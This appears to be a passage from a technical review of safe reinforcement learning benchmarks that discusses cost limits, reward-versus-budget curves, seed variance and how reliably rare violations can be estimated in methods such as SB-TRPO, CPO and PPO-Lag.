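Wagner and colleagues proposed SB-TRPO, one of the eleven methods they compared. They chose its safety bias $\beta$, the share of the available cost reduction that each update must achieve, after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, and used one value for all seven tasks. For the other ten methods, they kept the library's default settings and changed only the cost limit. They ran PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag with a single initial multiplier, 0.001, although they argue that Lagrangian methods are highly sensitive to this value when the cost limit is zero. The results show how those methods perform with their usual settings, and they might perform much better with tuning.

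The choice of $\beta$ also affects the balance between reward and safety. In a second version of SB-TRPO, which uses an extra network to estimate returns, raising $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.8 cut safe reward on Point Goal from 5.0 to 1.7 and raised safety probability from 0.51 to 0.69. Every value of $\beta$ below 1 leads to the same optimal policy in theory, but training stops long before that, so the choice of $\beta$ determines how much risk remains. Wagner and colleagues object to positive cost limits partly because people end up tuning them, but users of SB-TRPO have to tune $\beta$ in much the same way.

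### Raising the limit from 0 to 15

Wagner and colleagues also trained four of the other methods with a limit of 15. The table shows how the results changed on two of the four tasks they tried.

| Method | Car Circle, safe reward | Car Circle, safety probability | Point Goal, safe reward | Point Goal, safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.96 → 8.3 | 0.99 → 0.54 | −1.3 → 0.29 | 0.86 → 0.69 |
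| C-TRPO | 0.54 → 11 | 0.97 → 0.69 | −2.2 → 1.2 | 0.88 → 0.66 |
| RCPO | 10 → 9.4 | 0.90 → 0.61 | −0.01 → 1.0 | 0.85 → 0.71 |
| TRPO-Lag | 11 → 6.8 | 0.81 → 0.44 | 0.09 → −0.18 | 0.79 → 0.82 |

They conclude that on easier tasks, including Car Circle, the higher limit made the methods much less safe without substantially improving reward. The loss of safety is clear, and the claim about reward fits RCPO and TRPO-Lag. On Car Circle, however, CPO's safe reward rose almost ninefold and C-TRPO's rose twentyfold.

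Safe reward is also a poor measure of how much a looser limit improves performance. A limit of 15 on average cost permits a small violation in every episode, and a policy that commits one every time has a safe reward of zero however well it performs. This is roughly what happened on Swimmer Velocity, where all four methods had safety probabilities of at most 0.01 and safe rewards close to zero at a limit of 15. The robots may have swum much faster than under a tighter limit, but only plain reward could show this, and the comparison does not include it at this limit.

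On Point Goal, the higher limit removed most of SB-TRPO's advantage. C-TRPO with a limit of 15 had a safe reward of 1.2 and a safety probability of 0.66, compared with 1.6 and 0.68 for SB-TRPO, and both differences are within the spread across seeds. Even a designer who wants as few violations as possible may therefore do better by training some methods with a positive limit and measuring the violations directly. This would not have worked on Car Circle, where none of the four methods trained with a limit of 15 was nearly as safe as SB-TRPO.

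### Curves of reward against budget

Results at two budgets give only the endpoints of a curve of reward against budget. A few researchers have trained one method at several budgets, which gives an empirical curve like the exact one for the delivery robot.

With an expected-cost budget, the best possible reward never falls as the budget rises, and its curve is concave. A straight line through two points on the curve therefore lies on or above it outside the interval between them. If the best possible reward is 90 at a budget of 25 and 80 at a budget of 15, extending the line to a budget of zero shows that the best possible reward there is at most 65, and it may be far lower. Measured rewards come from imperfect training, so a bound calculated from them is only a rough guide.

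In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four simulated robot hands to play the piano under a limit on excess motor power. They used budgets of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, with three seeds each. Besides reward, they measured the F1 score, which is high only if the hands press most of the right keys and few wrong ones. With CPO, reward and F1 were lower at the two strict budgets than at the two loose ones, as one would expect. But with CUP, the loosest budget gave the lowest average F1 at the end of training.

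The looser limit cannot have caused CUP's low score at a budget of 144, because it still allows every policy that the stricter budgets allow. The policy may have earned more reward while playing more wrong notes, since training does not maximise F1. Otherwise the cause must be the training or chance variation between seeds. A measured curve that falls as the budget grows is a warning that its other points may also be noisy.

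At the strictest budget, 4.32, both methods finished with a higher average cost, so their rewards do not show what is achievable within that budget. Plotting reward against the cost each policy actually incurred avoids this misreading. The budget is probably feasible, since hands that barely move should use little power, but neither method met it within five million training steps.

How much a limit reduces reward or performance also depends on the kind of harm it covers. When Xu and colleagues restricted the range of the finger joints instead of motor power, CPO and another method reduced cost without losing reward or F1. Pressing keys takes power, so a power limit directly interferes with playing, but the hands can often play the same notes with their joints in a different position.

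In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag with cost budgets of 15, 25 and 35. PPO-Lag adapted to each budget, and moving from 25 to 15 lowered reward by substantially more than moving from 25 to 35 raised it, which matches a concave curve of reward against budget. In *HASARD*, they also found lower rewards at tighter budgets, though in some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in budget. Neither paper tested budgets near zero, where the curve can be steepest.

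When researchers train a separate policy for each point on a curve, as Xu and colleagues did, each point has its own random error, and a bump no larger than the spread across seeds may just be noise. *Saute RL* instead allows a single network to take the remaining budget as an input. The resulting curve may look smoother because all its points come from the same network, but they can also all be wrong in the same direction. The network may perform especially badly at budgets that were rare in training, so a designer interested in a budget near zero should check how often training included such budgets.

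### Is the task or the training to blame?

A strict limit may allow much more reward than any tested method earns. In the *CRAX* experiments, one task, Point Push, has a robot push a block to a goal among hazards. Three methods, PPO-Lag, P3O and a version of PPO with the controller by Stooke and colleagues, earned between 25 and 34. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered a setting that limits how far each update can change the policy. With this setting at 0.1 instead of 0.3, all three methods earned about 81 and overtook the previous leader, FOCOPS. The setting is unrelated to safety, and across the experiments such general settings affected reward far more than safety-specific ones did.

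The order of training can matter as much. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, an agent trained directly for 300 million steps earned a reward of 6.65 at an average cost of 3.89. Tomilin and colleagues trained another agent with the same method for the same number of steps, but split them equally across the three levels, starting with the easiest. It earned 18.82 at a cost of 4.90. The first agent's low reward was therefore mostly due to a failure to learn the task rather than to the safety constraint. Training directly for 500 million steps raised the reward to 13.51, a smaller gain than starting with easier levels gave.

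A policy that earns more reward within the same cost limit proves that the earlier reward was below what was attainable, but failing to find one proves little, because all the methods may share a weakness. On Point Push, three methods shared a weakness that changing one number fixed. Only an upper bound on the attainable reward can show that the task itself keeps the reward low.

### How many seeds are enough?

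Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different scores. To measure this, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in *CRAX* with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds because an occasional run learned nothing useful.

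A narrow interval from a few seeds can also occur by chance. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. The piano results, with three seeds per budget, are therefore suggestive at best, and small differences in comparisons with five seeds are weak evidence.

The number after a "±" sign also means different things in different papers. In the comparison by Wagner and colleagues, it is the standard deviation across seeds, which measures how much training runs vary. With five seeds, the standard error of the mean is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt5$.

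For safety, the standard deviation is often more useful than the average, because the owner will deploy one policy, not the average of five. On Hopper Velocity, TRPO-Lag had a safety probability of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that average. This fits a case in which three of the five policies were always safe and the other two broke the limit in every episode. An owner with those five policies could test each one and keep a good one, but would need new episodes to confirm the choice.

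A count of how often each method stayed within its budget does not show this spread or how far any method went over. By this measure, PPO-Lag was the safest method in *CRAX*, staying within budget in 96% of cases. P3O did so in 71%, but it most often had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. A method with an average cost of 26 fails this test just as one with a cost of 200 does, and a method that never causes harm gets no more credit than one with a cost of 24.

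### Risks too small for a benchmark to show

A safety probability of 1.0 in a table is weaker evidence than it looks. If one fixed policy completes 50 episodes without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation probability is still 5.8%. With 128 episodes, the number used for evaluation in *CRAX*, the bound is 2.3%. The delivery robot's short route has a collision probability of 2%, but it would complete 50 runs without a collision 36% of the time, and a table could not then distinguish it from a route a thousand times safer.

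More test episodes would fix this part of the problem, and they are easy to run in simulation. But a policy can only learn to avoid accidents that happen during its training. A full-length episode in *HASARD* lasts 2,100 steps, so a run of 500 million steps contains about 240,000 full-length episodes. If an accident has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each episode, there is a 79% chance that it never happens during training.

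Benchmark designers avoid this by making hazards common, which lets researchers compare methods in a reasonable time. An agent that ignored costs in the hardest version of Remedy Rush picked up about 68 harmful items per episode. A method that succeeds there can suppress frequent, visible violations, but this is little evidence that it would reduce a risk from one in a thousand to one in a million, because nearly every batch of training data would then have no violations.

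Current methods are still far from that range on the harder tasks. With a limit of zero, the best safety probability on Point Goal was 0.88, so about one episode in eight was unsafe. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods. They recommend adding separate safeguards when deploying a trained policy.
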